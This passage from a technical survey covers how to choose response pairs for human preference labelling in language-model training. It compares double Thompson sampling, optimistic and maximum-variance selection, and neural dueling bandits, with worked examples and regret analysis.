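3. Give every candidate the score $w^\top\phi_n$.
4. Take the candidate with the highest score as the first response.
5. Draw a new weight vector $w'$, score all the candidates again and take the best as the second response.
6. If the second response is the same as the first, repeat step 5.
7. After $K$ failed tries, pick the second response at random from the other candidates.

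Dwaracherla and colleagues introduced this procedure for language models, using an epistemic network instead of a Bayesian head. For each draw, they feed the network a new random index, and the other steps are the same.

To draw $w$, the learner factors the covariance as $\Sigma = LL^\top$ and computes $\hat\theta + L\varepsilon$, where the entries of $\varepsilon$ are independent standard normals. The factorisation takes about $d^3/3$ operations, or 23 billion for 4,096 features. Often the learner can more easily draw the $N$ rewards directly from their joint Gaussian, which has means $\hat\theta^\top\phi_n$ and covariances $\phi_n^\top\Sigma\phi_m$. With 100 candidates, it then factors only a 100 × 100 matrix.

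The learner must score all the responses in a round with the same $w$. In the worked example, C's reward is always half of A's, so C beats A only if the first weight is negative, which happens 14% of the time. If the learner drew each reward separately, C would beat A 32% of the time. Using the same $w$ also means that features shared by all the responses to a prompt don't affect the choice.

### How often each pair comes up

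After the ten comparisons in the worked example, $\theta_1$ has mean 0.58 and variance 0.30, and $\theta_2$ has mean 0 and variance 1. Each candidate scores highest in a different region of the $(\theta_1, \theta_2)$ plane, and the probability that a draw selects it is the integral of the posterior density over that region.

| Candidate | Reward | Best when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $\theta_1$ | $\theta_1 > 0$ and $\theta_2 < \theta_1$ | 64% |
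| B | $\theta_2$ | $\theta_1 > 0$ and $\theta_2 > \theta_1$ | 22% |
| D | $\theta_2 - \theta_1$ | $\theta_1 < 0$ and $\theta_2 > 1.5\,\theta_1$ | 9% |
| C | $\theta_1/2$ | $\theta_1 < 0$ and $\theta_2 < 1.5\,\theta_1$ | 5% |

D has the most uncertain reward of the four, but Thompson sampling selects it less than half as often as B. The two share the second feature, so a draw that gives D a high reward usually gives B a higher one.

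If $p_i$ is the probability that a draw selects candidate $i$, and the learner redraws until the second response differs from the first, the pair $\{i, j\}$ comes up with probability

$$p_i p_j\left(\frac{1}{1-p_i} + \frac{1}{1-p_j}\right).$$

The next table gives these probabilities. It also gives them for a variant that always chooses the response with the highest estimated reward, here A, as the first response and uses Thompson sampling only for the second.

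| Pair | Double Thompson sampling | Greedy first response | Standard deviation of reward difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 56% | 60% | 1.14 |
| A and D | 23% | 26% | 1.49 |
| A and C | 12% | 14% | 0.28 |
| B and D | 5% | 0% | 0.55 |
| B and C | 3% | 0% | 1.04 |
| C and D | 1% | 0% | 1.30 |

The two rules behave similarly here because A appears in 92% of the pairs that double Thompson sampling picks. They would differ more if several candidates had similar chances of being best. Both rules compare A with C about one time in eight, although the model's estimate of the difference between them is already fairly certain. Each draw is meant to find a good response, and neither accounts for how informative the comparison would be.

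Near-duplicates make this worse. If the candidate set also contained a paraphrase of A with identical features, steps 4 to 6 would pair A with its paraphrase 30% of the time, and that comparison would give the head no information.

The number of tries $K$ matters little at first. When A is the first response, each redraw returns A again 64% of the time, so ten tries all fail about once in 90 rounds. Once the posterior puts A first in 99% of draws, ten tries all fail 90% of the time, and the second response is usually random. With a larger $K$, the second response would more often be the runner-up, which is better for live users than a random one.

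### From fixed options to language-model responses

The idea of two separate draws comes from *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits* (Wu and Liu, 2016). Its algorithm chooses among a fixed set of $M$ options and has no reward function. It counts the wins in every pair and keeps a separate Beta posterior for each pair's win probability. To choose the first option, it draws a win probability for every pair and picks the option that beats the most others in those draws. To choose the second, it makes fresh draws and picks the option most likely to beat the first.

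The second option may be the same as the first. Comparing the winner with itself gives no information but adds no regret, and a learner must eventually do this for its total regret to stop growing. The language-model version rules it out in step 6, which makes sense with paid raters because comparing a response with itself wastes a label. As a result, every comparison adds some regret unless two candidates are equally good.

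Wu and Liu also needed confidence bounds to exclude options that were unlikely to be winners. They give an example in which option 1 beats every other option 50.1% of the time, while option 2 beats everything except option 1 with certainty. In the Thompson samples, option 2 nearly always beats more options than option 1 does, so without the exclusions the learner could keep choosing it for a long time. The Bradley-Terry model rules this out because if option 1 has a higher reward than option 2, it must beat each remaining option at least as often as option 2 does.

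With the exclusions, Wu and Liu proved that regret grows as $M^2\log T$ over $T$ rounds. Their bound improves to $M\log T + M^2\log\log T$ if one option beats all the others. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits*, by Li, Zhao and Gu (2024), points out that the method does not carry over to changing options because it relies on counts of past comparisons between the same options. A language model writes new responses for every prompt, so a reward function on features is needed to apply past comparisons to them.

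Other rules use Thompson sampling for only one of the two choices. Relative Confidence Sampling, which Wu and Liu describe as a forerunner of their method, draws the first option and picks the second by its upper confidence bound. It did well in experiments but had no regret guarantee. Dwaracherla and colleagues considered pairing the highest-scoring response with a more random one, using a reward model without uncertainty estimates. Giving the two choices different amounts of randomness did not improve their results.

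### Prompts sent out in batches

Raters take time to answer, so a system usually sends out many comparisons before it learns from any of them. Dwaracherla and colleagues used batches of 32 prompts. The posterior stays the same throughout a batch, so if all 32 prompts offered the four candidates of the worked example, a rule without randomness would send the same pair 32 times. Double Thompson sampling would send A and B about 18 times, A and D about seven times, A and C about four times, and the other pairs about three times in total.

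If one direction in feature space has the most uncertainty, a deterministic rule will tend to probe it with every prompt in the batch, although differences between prompts give any rule some variety. Thompson sampling spreads the comparisons over the directions that could affect which response is best, but the learner must make new draws of $w$ for each prompt. Using a single $w$ for the whole batch would bias all the choices in the same direction.

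The draws still don't account for comparisons already being sent to raters. The first comparison of A and B reduces the variance of their reward difference from 1.30 to 1.00, while the eighteenth reduces it by only 0.01.

*Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Menet, Terzić et al., 2025) cites theoretical work showing that batched Thompson sampling matches the one-at-a-time version in the long run. In the paper's own protein-design experiments, larger batches (up to 16) reached a given score in fewer rounds but needed somewhat more measurements in total.

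### Regret guarantees

Most theory on linear Thompson sampling concerns a learner that picks one option per round and receives a numerical reward. The regret bounds depend on whether one averages over problems or considers the worst case.

If the true weights come from the prior and the noise matches the model's assumptions, the average regret grows as $d\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit*, a 2026 paper, gives a more precise rate of $\sigma d\sqrt{T} + dr\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_0)}$, with matching upper and lower bounds. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $r$ is the largest length of a feature vector and $\Sigma_0$ is the prior covariance. The second term does not grow with $T$, so a prior that is too wide adds a one-off loss, but that loss can be large. With 4,096 features, $\sigma = r = 1$ and $\Sigma_0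 = I$, the second term is larger than the first until round 4,096, ignoring constants.

The known worst-case regret guarantee for Thompson sampling is $d\sqrt{dT}$, and it requires the learner to multiply the posterior variance by about $d$ before drawing. Optimistic methods achieve $d\sqrt{T}$ even in the worst case, which is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$, or 64 for 4,096 features. *On Worst-case Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling* (Hamidi and Bayati, 2020) shows that the algorithm itself can fail without the inflated variance, by constructing problems in which regret then grows in proportion to $T$ for a time exponential in $d$. This failure requires only a mismatch between the assumed and true prior or noise level, and it can occur even if the data are less noisy than the model assumes.

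A simple version of their argument has two options. One has features of zero, so its reward is known to be 0. The other has features that point along the current error in the weights, so the model badly underestimates its reward. The learner would pick this second option only if the sampled weights deviated from $\hat\theta$ in the same direction. But a random deviation spreads over all $d$ directions, and typically only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its length lies along any one of them. The learner therefore keeps picking the zero option, whose reward gives no information about the weights.

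This two-option version would not work against step 6, because the rater would always see both candidates, but adding candidates could again keep the rater from seeing the good one. Hamidi and Bayati also prove that a much smaller inflation suffices when the best options point in sufficiently varied directions. A stream of varied prompts may well meet that condition.

*Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling*, by Jaiswal, Pati and colleagues (2026), interprets the inflation as a change to the posterior. They raise the probability of the data to a power $\alpha$ below 1, which weakens the evidence relative to the prior. For a Laplace posterior, this multiplies each comparison's contribution to the precision by $\alpha$. Setting $\alpha$ proportional to $1/d$ gives regret of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt{T}\log T$ for a broad class of reward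 distributions. They also prove a lower bound of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$ with the same $\alpha$, so the extra factor comes from the inflation.

Following this prescription literally would work poorly with language-model features. With $\alpha = 1/4096$, each comparison would count as only 1/4,096 of a comparison. If we multiplied the variances in the worked example by 4,096, D would be picked most often, about 35% of the time, despite having the lowest estimate.

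### Feel-good Thompson sampling

A different remedy makes the draws more optimistic without widening them in every direction. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds a term to the posterior that favours reward functions under which high rewards were available in past rounds. Li, Zhao and Gu adapted it to comparisons. Each of their two draws comes from its own posterior,

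$$p(\theta) \propto p_0(\theta)\exp\!\Big(\sum_i \Big[-\eta\log\!\big(1+e^{-\theta^\top z_i}\big) + \mu\max_{y}\,\theta^\top\big(\phi(x_i,y)-\phi(x_i,\tilde y_i)\big)\Big]\Big).$$

Here $p_0$ is the prior and $z_i$ is the winner's features minus the loser's in comparison $i$. The first term in the square brackets is the usual Bradley-Terry fit. The second is the "feel-good" term, which measures the margin by which the best available response would have beaten $\tilde y_i$, the response that the other draw selected in that round. With $\mu = 0.1$, a reward function with a margin of 2 on some past prompt gains a factor of $e^{0.2} \approx 1.22$ over one with no margin. Setting $\mu = 0$ and $\eta = 1$ gives ordinary double Thompson sampling.

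Li, Zhao and Gu prove that regret then grows as $d\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithmic factors, which matches the best any method can achieve on linear contextual dueling bandits. Their proof relies on the two draws being independent given the past, and their algorithm allows both to select the same response, so the proof does not cover the redrawing in step 6. On synthetic data, their algorithm had much lower regret than four optimistic algorithms.

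The maximum in the feel-good term makes the posterior non-Gaussian, so a neural-linear system can no longer use rank-one updates. Li, Zhao and Gu suggest Langevin Monte Carlo instead, which produces draws by taking many noisy gradient steps. The learner would also have to store the features of every past candidate, including those no rater saw. With 100 candidates and 4,096 features, that takes 1.6 megabytes per prompt, or 16 gigabytes for 10,000 prompts.

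### Beyond linear rewards

Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, drop the assumption of linearity and allow decisions with several steps. Each round, their algorithm draws one value function from the posterior and follows the policy that is best under it. A rater compares the result with one from the previous round's policy, which was best under the previous draw, so each round needs only one new draw.

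Feng and Fu prove that regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$, multiplied by the number of steps and by the square roots of two measures of how complex the class of value functions is. For linear functions, both measures grow roughly in proportion to $d$, so the bound has the familiar order $d\sqrt{T}$. Another factor, $\kappa$, accounts for the least informative comparison possible. They give $\kappa = 2$ for the Bradley-Terry model, but this looks too low. The slope of the logistic function never exceeds 1/4, so by their own definition $\kappa$ must be at least 4.

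The theorem assumes exact draws from the posterior and a perfect method for finding the best policy under each draw. Feng and Fu say that computing the posterior is the bottleneck. They also note that their bound can become linear in $T$ for a general finite set of functions, because averages of those functions need not belong to the set. The result therefore supports Thompson sampling in principle, but a practical system has to approximate both the posterior draws and the search for the best policy.

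### When the posterior is only approximate

For any error threshold, Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019), in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, construct approximate posteriors that always stay within it and still make regret grow in proportion to $T$. An approximation can put slightly too much probability on a bad option, so that the learner picks it at a constant rate forever. It can also give the best option no probability, so that the learner never tries it and the true posterior never becomes sharp enough to expose the error.

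They show both problems in a small simulation. Two options have average rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, but their prior means are 0.1 and 0.9, with standard deviations of 0.5. In the first round, exact sampling picks the better option 13% of the time. If the approximation multiplies the standard deviations by 4.5, that rises to 40%, but the learner explores too much in later rounds. If it multiplies them by 0.3, the learner picks the better option in only about one of every 12,000 first-round draws. Over 100 rounds, both approximations had higher regret than exact sampling.

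The Kalman filter described earlier is overconfident when raters are noisy, so it would explore too little. In the worked example, C or D would be best in about 1% of draws from its posterior, compared with 14% of draws from the Laplace posterior.

Phan and colleagues' remedy is forced exploration, which picks an option at random with a small probability. This probability must shrink to zero, but slowly enough that every option keeps getting tried. A probability of $1/t$ in round $t$ is enough, and it adds only about ten random picks over 10,000 rounds. For approximations that miss parts of the posterior, forced exploration makes average regret go to zero even if the error is large. More exploration does not help if the approximation keeps choosing a bad option. The random fallback in step 7 acts in a similar way, because an overconfident posterior triggers it more often.

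Another remedy is to make the approximation improve as data accumulate. *On Thompson Sampling with Langevin Algorithms* (2020) gives an example in which an error that shrinks as $n^{-\alpha}$ after $n$ observations leads to regret of at least order $T^{1-\alpha}$. To keep regret logarithmic, the error must shrink about as fast as $1/n$. The paper also works out how much computation Langevin sampling needs for low regret. The error of a Laplace approximation typically shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ when the data cover every direction. In the paper's example, that rate would mean regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, which is no worse than the rate in the linear guarantees.

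*Optimal Regret Is Achievable with Bounded Approximate Inference Error* (2022) examines which approximation errors are tolerable. One measure of error penalises an approximation for missing plausible reward functions, and another penalises it for including implausible ones. Controlling only one can leave regret linear, but controlling both makes sub-linear regret possible. The paper stresses that the linear-regret examples are worst cases and do not show that Thompson sampling fails on average. Still, they are a reason to check the width of a posterior as well as the accuracy of its predictions.

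### Training the generator towards the optimum

In principle, Thompson sampling picks the best of all possible responses under the drawn reward function. No system can find that response by search, because there are too many candidates and text offers no gradient to follow from one to a better one. Menet and colleagues note that even the possible proteins of 100 amino acids outnumber the atoms in the observable universe.

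Taking the best of $N$ samples avoids the search but limits the learner to what the language model already tends to write. If one response in a hundred uses a promising approach, 16 samples include at least one 15% of the time, and 100 samples do so 63% of the time. When no sample uses the approach, the learner can't select it, even if the draw strongly favours it.

Menet and colleagues train the generator instead. A Thompson draw selects each output $x$ with the probability that $x$ is the best one, so a model that wrote each output with that probability would perform Thompson sampling simply by generating text. Their method, ToSFiT, fine-tunes a language model $\pi$ towards this target by maximising

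$$\mathcal{V}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\Big[\mu_x + \sqrt{-2\ln\pi(x)}\;\sigma_x\Big],$$

an objective due to O'Donoghue and Lattimore. Here $\mu_x$ and $\sigma_x$ are the posterior mean and standard deviation of the output's reward. The bonus depends on how often the model already writes the output: it is 1.2 standard deviations for an output with probability 50% and 3.0 for one with probability 1%. Training therefore makes uncertain outputs more likely until their shrinking bonus no longer justifies a further increase.

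The objective's maximum only approximates Thompson sampling. In the worked example, it gives A a probability of 44% instead of the exact 64%, B 32% instead of 22%, and D 19% instead of 9%, while C gets 5% either way. The objective uses each output's uncertainty but ignores the covariances, and in this example it explores more than exact Thompson sampling.

ToSFiT starts by scoring 16 outputs of the pretrained model. It then computes a posterior with a linear model on fixed features, which amounts to a Bayesian head trained on numerical scores. In each round, the model generates 16 outputs and takes one gradient step on the objective, and the system measures the score of one output. Menet and colleagues prove a regret bound with two parts. The first grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, and the second is the sum of how far the trained model falls short of the maximum of $\mathcal{V}$ in each round.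 If the model always falls short by a constant amount, the second part grows in proportion to $T$.

The experiments tested ToSFiT on answering a customer-service question, finding heat-stable proteins and designing quantum circuits, with models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Averaged over 25 runs, ToSFiT found higher-scoring outputs than seven alternatives. One alternative, ordinary Thompson sampling on a fixed pool of 1,000 generated candidates, found good outputs sooner than unguided generation but could not select anything outside that pool. In the protein task, each step took 1.08 seconds to generate candidates, 0.21 seconds to fine-tune the model and a third of a millisecond to update the posterior.

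Two further tests fit the theory. Leaving the number of qubits out of the prompt made the quantum-circuit results much worse, so the method depends on a good starting model. A high learning rate helped at first on the customer-service question, but the model then lost what it had learned in pretraining and stopped improving.

These tasks are easier than learning from raters. The scores are numerical and nearly noiseless, and each task has a single prompt. In the text task, the prompt is "How do I reset my password?" and the reward is a response's similarity to a hidden answer, as measured by an embedding model. The Bayesian head uses the first 256 entries of the same model's embeddings, so its features suit the reward unusually well. If the data were comparisons, the Laplace posterior could supply $\mu_x$ and $\sigma_x$, and two independent samples from the trained model would form an approximate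 double Thompson pair without a selection step. Menet and colleagues did not test this.

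## Selecting response pairs by optimism or by largest uncertainty

Thompson sampling scores all candidates with one randomly drawn reward function. Optimism instead gives each candidate the highest reward that any plausible reward function would give it. For a Bayesian head, the plausible weight vectors form an ellipsoid around the estimate,

$$\mathcal{E} = \big\{\theta : (\theta-\hat\theta)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\theta-\hat\theta) \le \beta^2\big\},$$

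which is narrow in directions that many comparisons have covered and wide elsewhere. To find the highest reward for a response with features $\phi$, write any $\theta$ in the ellipsoid as $\hat\theta + \Sigma^{1/2}u$, where $u$ has length at most $\beta$. The reward becomes $\hat\theta^\top\phi + u^\top\Sigma^{1/2}\phi$. The last term is largest when $u$ points along $\Sigma^{1/2}\phi$ and has length $\beta$, which gives the upper confidence bound

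$$U(\phi) = \hat\theta^\top\phi + \beta\sqrt{\phi^\top\Sigma\phi}.$$

The score is therefore the mean reward plus $\beta$ standard deviations. These are the scores for the four candidates of the worked example:

| Candidate | Mean | Standard deviation | Score, $\beta = 1$ | Score, $\beta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.58 | 0.55 | 1.13 | 1.68 |
| B | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| C | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
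| D | −0.58 | 1.14 | 0.56 | 1.70 |

The simplest rule is to show the rater the two candidates with the highest scores. With $\beta = 1$ these are A and B. With $\beta = 2$ they are B and D, because D's bonus raises its score just above A's. B and D make a poor pair because the second feature cancels from their difference. Both get a large bonus for the same uncertainty, but comparing them doesn't reduce it.

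The $\beta$ needed depends on whether it must cover one response's reward or the whole weight vector. Under the posterior, a single response's reward exceeds its bound 16% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 2.3% of the time with $\beta = 2$. For the ellipsoid to contain the whole weight vector with 95% probability, $\beta$ must be about 2.4 with two features and about 65 with 4,096. A bonus of 65 standard deviations would far exceed most estimated rewards, so in practice $\beta$ is a setting to tune.

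### Why the bonuses add up to low regret

Regret proofs need an ellipsoid that contains the true weights $\theta^*$ whether or not the prior is right. Write each label as $c_i = \sigma(\theta^{*\top}z_i) + \varepsilon_i$, where the noise $\varepsilon_i$ averages zero. The gradient of the log-posterior vanishes at $\hat\theta$, and rearranging that equation gives

$$G(\hat\theta - \theta^*) = \sum_i \varepsilon_i z_i - \lambda\theta^*, \qquad G = \lambda I + \sum_i \sigma'(\xi_i)\,z_iz_i^\top,$$

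where each $\xi_i$ lies between the true and the estimated reward difference. Let $\kappa$ be the smallest slope of the logistic function over the reward differences that can occur, and let $V = (\lambda/\kappa) I + \sum_i z_iz_i^\top$. Then $G$ is at least $\kappa V$, and with the notation $\|v\|_M = \sqrt{v^\top M v}$,

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_V \le \frac{1}{\kappa}\,\Big\|\sum_i\varepsilon_iz_i - \lambda\theta^*\Big\|_{V^{-1}}.$$

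The noise terms largely cancel, so the right-hand side grows only as $\sqrt{d\log T}/\kappa$ over $T$ comparisons. *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2020) gives an explicit radius that holds after some initial rounds, with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\frac{1}{2\kappa}\sqrt{\frac d2\log\Big(1+\frac{2t}{d}\Big)+\log\frac1\delta}.$$

With 4,096 features, 10,000 comparisons, $\delta = 0.05$ and reward differences of up to 3, the radius is about 670. Using this radius as $\beta$ would make the bonuses very large relative to the reward differences. As with the one-pass guarantee described earlier, the theory supports the shape of the bonus but not its size.

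The regret argument is easiest to follow for a rule that pairs the response with the highest estimated reward, $y_1$, with the response $y_2$ that has the highest upper bound on its lead over $y_1$. Let $s = \|z\|_{V^{-1}}$ be the uncertainty of the reward difference between $y_1$ and $y_2$, and let $\beta$ be the ellipsoid's radius. If the ellipsoid contains $\theta^*$, the best response leads $y_1$ by at most its own upper bound. That bound is no higher than $y_2$'s, which is at most $\beta s$ because $y_2$'s estimated lead is zero or negative. A similar argument shows that $y_2$ falls short of the best response by at most $2\beta s$. The round's regret is the average of the two shortfalls, so it is at most $\tfrac32\beta s$.

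It remains to add up $s$ over the rounds. Each comparison multiplies the determinant of $V$ by $1+s^2$. The logarithm of that determinant can grow only by about $d\log T$, so the sum of $s^2$ is of that order too. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the sum of $s$ is then at most about $\sqrt{T\,d\log T}$. Multiplying by $\beta$, which is of order $\sqrt{d\log T}/\kappa$, gives regret of order

$$\frac{d\sqrt T}{\kappa}$$

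up to logarithmic factors. A learner that keeps showing an uncertain pair soon makes it certain, so it cannot keep paying for the same mistake.

The factor $1/\kappa$ comes from nearly predictable comparisons. It is about 5 if reward differences stay below 1, 22 if they can reach 3, and 405 if they can reach 6. The weighted precision matrix that Li and colleagues use in their one-pass method reduces this factor to its square root. Even without this factor, $d\sqrt T$ is smaller than $T$ only after $d^2$ comparisons, or about 17 million for 4,096 features. The bound therefore gives no useful guarantee for a typical labelling budget, although actual regret may be much lower.

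Later work dropped the assumption that the reward is linear. Saha and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability*, assume only that the true table of pairwise preferences belongs to a known class of functions. Their algorithm achieves the optimal regret rate under a stricter definition of regret, and it runs in polynomial time given a routine for online regression. This settled an open problem from Dudík et al. (2015).

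### Adding a constant to every feature vector

A rater's choice depends only on feature differences, so adding the same vector $c$ to the features of every response leaves every comparison and the posterior unchanged. It does change the UCB scores. In the worked example, adding $c = (0,-1)$ changes A to $(1,-1)$, B to $(0,0)$, C to $(0.5,-1)$ and D to $(-1,0)$. B's reward then has no uncertainty, while A and C have the full uncertainty of the second feature. With $\beta = 2$, the scores are 2.87 for A, 2.37 for C, 0.52 for D and 0 for B. The learner would therefore compare A with C instead of B with D, even though the reward difference between A and C is the most certain of the six pairs.

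Under a Thompson draw $w$, $c$ adds the same number, $w^\top c$, to every candidate's score, so the ranking stays the same. Under optimism, the ranking can change because each candidate's bound comes from a different weight vector. A's original bound uses a high first weight and B's uses a high second weight, and $c$ contributes a different amount under each.

If $c$ is large compared with the differences between responses, the bonus is approximately a constant plus $\beta\,\phi^\top\Sigma c/\sqrt{c^\top\Sigma c}$. The learner then ranks responses as if the weights were

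$$\hat\theta + \beta\,\frac{\Sigma c}{\sqrt{c^\top\Sigma c}},$$

which is a single point on the surface of the ellipsoid. It has become a greedy learner with an arbitrary bias. Language-model features invite this problem, since properties of the prompt such as its topic or language may add a similar vector to the features of every response. More labels would not remove the bias, because the weights of such shared features stay uncertain.

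The remedy is to put the bonus on the reward difference from a reference response:

$$U(\phi \mid \phi_{\text{ref}}) = \hat\theta^\top(\phi-\phi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\sqrt{(\phi-\phi_{\text{ref}})^\top\Sigma\,(\phi-\phi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

The bonus has to measure the uncertainty of the comparison that the rater will make, so the natural reference is the other response in the pair. Subtracting its features cancels the constant vector. With A as the first response, $\beta = 1$ gives B a score of 0.56, D 0.32 and C −0.02, so the learner compares A with B. With $\beta = 2$, D scores 1.81 and B 1.70, so it compares A with D. The switch happens at about $\beta = 1.7$. Subtracting the average features of the candidate set would also remove the constant, but A and C would then have the two highest scores for both values of $\beta$.

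### Choosing the most uncertain pair

Maximum-variance selection, also called infomax, drops the estimated reward from the score and picks the pair whose outcome is most uncertain under the posterior:

$$(y, y') = \arg\max_{y,\,y'} \ \mathrm{Var}\big(\sigma(\theta^\top z)\big), \qquad z = \phi(x,y)-\phi(x,y').$$

Asghari and colleagues use this rule in their large experiments. A simpler version maximises the variance of the reward difference itself, $z^\top\Sigma z$, which requires no integration. Both versions depend only on differences, so constant vectors don't affect them.

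In the worked example, both versions pick A against D. The reward difference for this pair has a standard deviation of 1.49, and the preference probability has a variance of 0.058, compared with 0.048 for A against B. The two versions differ on pairs where raters would almost certainly prefer one response. If one response leads another by an estimated 5, with a standard deviation of 1.5, the reward difference is about as uncertain as that between A and D, but the variance of the preference probability is only about 0.001, so the probability version would skip the pair.

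Comparing A with D is useful even though D has the lowest estimated reward of the four. One such label reduces the variance of the reward difference between A and B from 1.30 to 0.97, while a direct comparison of A and B reduces it to 1.00. A and D differ by as much as A and B in the second feature and by twice as much in the first, so the label gives more information about the weights. However, showing A and D leads to higher regret, which matters if live users see the pairs. If the estimates are right, showing A and D gives up 0.58 in reward, compared with 0.29 for A and B.

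The rule wastes labels when the uncertainty concerns only responses nobody would want. Suppose the candidate set also contains E and F, both in the wrong language and with an estimated reward of −4 each. They differ in a third feature that only such responses have, and their reward difference has a standard deviation of 2. The variance of the preference probability is then about 0.099, so the rule picks E against F. The rater's answer shows which of two bad responses is less bad but leaves the uncertainty between A and B at 1.30. Thompson sampling would almost never choose this pair. Training the language model online limits this waste because the model gradually stops writing responses like E and F.

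Researchers disagree about how useful it is to compare poor responses. In *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024) argue that when a company pays for labels, comparing two bad responses harms no one. Comparing two excellent responses with similar features, however, is nearly worthless. Their method chooses all the comparisons before any rater answers, which is possible because it measures uncertainty with the plain sum of $zz^\top$, which does not depend on the labels. Assuming the reward is linear in known features, they prove that the largest remaining loss on any prompt matches a lower bound up to constants and logarithmic factors.

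Verma, Lin and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view in *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits*. They argue that poor responses provide less useful information because the goal is to find the best response to each prompt. This is false in the worked example, because what a linear model learns from D also applies to B. Their argument is stronger if the true reward is not linear in the features, because the weights that separate bad responses may then be of little use for separating good ones.

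Deterministic rules like these can fill a batch with near-identical comparisons. The learner can partly fix this by updating $\Sigma$ as soon as it sends a pair out, since the rank-one update uses the current estimate of $p(1-p)$ but not the rater's answer. With these immediate updates, if every prompt in a batch offered the four original candidates, the variance rule for reward differences would send A against D ten times before switching to B against C.

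### Network gradients as features

The neural-linear method ignores uncertainty in every layer except the last. *Neural Dueling Bandits* accounts for uncertainty in all the layers by using gradients as features. The output of a very wide network changes almost linearly with small changes to its weights, so the gradient of the output with respect to all the weights can replace $\phi$ as the feature vector. If the last layer is linear, the part of the gradient for that layer's weights is $\phi$ itself, and the neural-linear method uses only this part.

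The first response is the one with the highest estimated reward. As in the regret sketch above, the UCB version then picks the candidate with the highest upper bound on its lead over the first response, and the paper's regret bound has the same factor of 3/2. The Thompson version instead draws each candidate's lead from a Gaussian centered on the estimated lead, with a standard deviation proportional to the uncertainty used in the UCB version. It draws separately for each candidate, without accounting for the covariances between them.

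The regret bound replaces the number of features with an effective dimension $\tilde d$, the log-determinant of a matrix built from all possible pairs in all rounds. The bound is of order $\tilde d\sqrt T/\kappa$, plus a smaller term, so it grows more slowly than the number of rounds $T$ if $\tilde d$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt T$. The proof also needs an extremely wide network, because the approximation error shrinks with the width $m$ only as $m^{-1/6}$ but grows with $T$ as $T^{4/3}$. To keep the error at $1/T$, the width must grow as $T^{14}$, so even 100 rounds would require a width of about $10^{28}$, ignoring constants.

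The networks in the experiments have two hidden layers of 50 units and recompute their gradient features as they train, whereas the theory assumes features fixed at the start. Each round offers five candidates, each with five random input features. The true rewards are $10(x^\top\theta)^2$ or $\cos(3x^\top\theta)$. Over 20 repetitions, both neural methods had much lower regret than three methods with linear rewards, whose regret grew in proportion to time. But each reward function gives $x$ and $-x$ the same value, and the inputs are symmetric around zero, so the best linear fit is flat and cannot distinguish good candidates from bad ones. The experiment therefore shows the value of a flexible reward model, but it does not test the bonus, because the main comparison has no neural learner without one.

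Neural-ADB, an algorithm by Verma and colleagues, extends this method to a learner that can also choose the prompt. It picks the prompt with the most uncertain pair of responses. For that prompt, it then compares the response with the highest estimated reward against a second response chosen by optimism or by a Thompson draw. The choice of prompt matters because, as Verma and colleagues note from earlier work, choosing prompts uniformly at random can leave a constant gap to the best policy.

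They prove that the worst loss on any prompt falls as $\sqrt{\tilde d/T}$. The proof assumes that the comparisons eventually cover every direction of the gradient space, which is implausible for a network with more weights than there are distinct pairs. The theorem as stated also assumes an upper bound on the average information per comparison, but the argument seems to need a lower bound.

The experiments again use synthetic rewards, now with 20 input features, ten candidates and ten repetitions, but some of the baselines also have neural reward models. The optimistic version had the lowest average loss and regret on all three reward functions, and the lowest worst-case loss on two of them. This is better evidence that the method of choosing responses matters. However, the network had only 3,550 weights, and a matrix over all the gradients of a language model with billions of weights would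 be too large to store.

### A learned count instead of a matrix

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, bring optimism to full-size language models. Their theory is neural-linear: $\phi$ is the language model's last hidden state, the reward is $\theta^\top\phi$, and the regret bound is of order $d\sqrt T$ divided by the smallest logistic slope. They put the bonus into the objective for training the language model, so that it writes more responses with uncertain rewards:

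$$\text{bonus}(\pi) = \xi\,\big\|\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\,\phi(x,y)\big\|_{(\Sigma_D+\lambda I)^{-1}}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the language model, $\xi$ plays the part of $\beta$, and $\Sigma_D$ is the average of $zz^\top$ over the comparisons so far.

This bonus is computed from raw features with no reference subtracted, so it depends on the constant vector. The regret bound has a related weakness. Summing the bonuses works if each round's bonus is computed for the same vector that the comparison adds to the matrix, but here the comparison adds a feature difference while the bonus uses the features themselves. If one feature has the same value for every response, no comparison ever reduces its part of the bonus, and it is hard to see how the sum could grow only as $\sqrt T$.

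The practical algorithm, COPO, avoids the matrix. If every prompt and response had its own feature and raters scored responses one at a time, the matrix of summed $\phi\phi^\top$ would be diagonal and the bonus for a response would be $1/\sqrt{N+\lambda}$, where $N$ is how often it has appeared. Responses almost never repeat, so COPO estimates a count that similar responses share. Each time a response appears, the system flips a set of coins, labels heads as 1 and tails as −1, and trains a small network to predict the results from the language model's last hidden state. The network has two hidden layers, with 32 and 20 units. The best prediction for a response seen $N$ times is the average of its $N$ results, and the mean square of that average is $1/N$. After four appearances, the mean square is about 0.25 and the bonus, its square root, is about 0.5.

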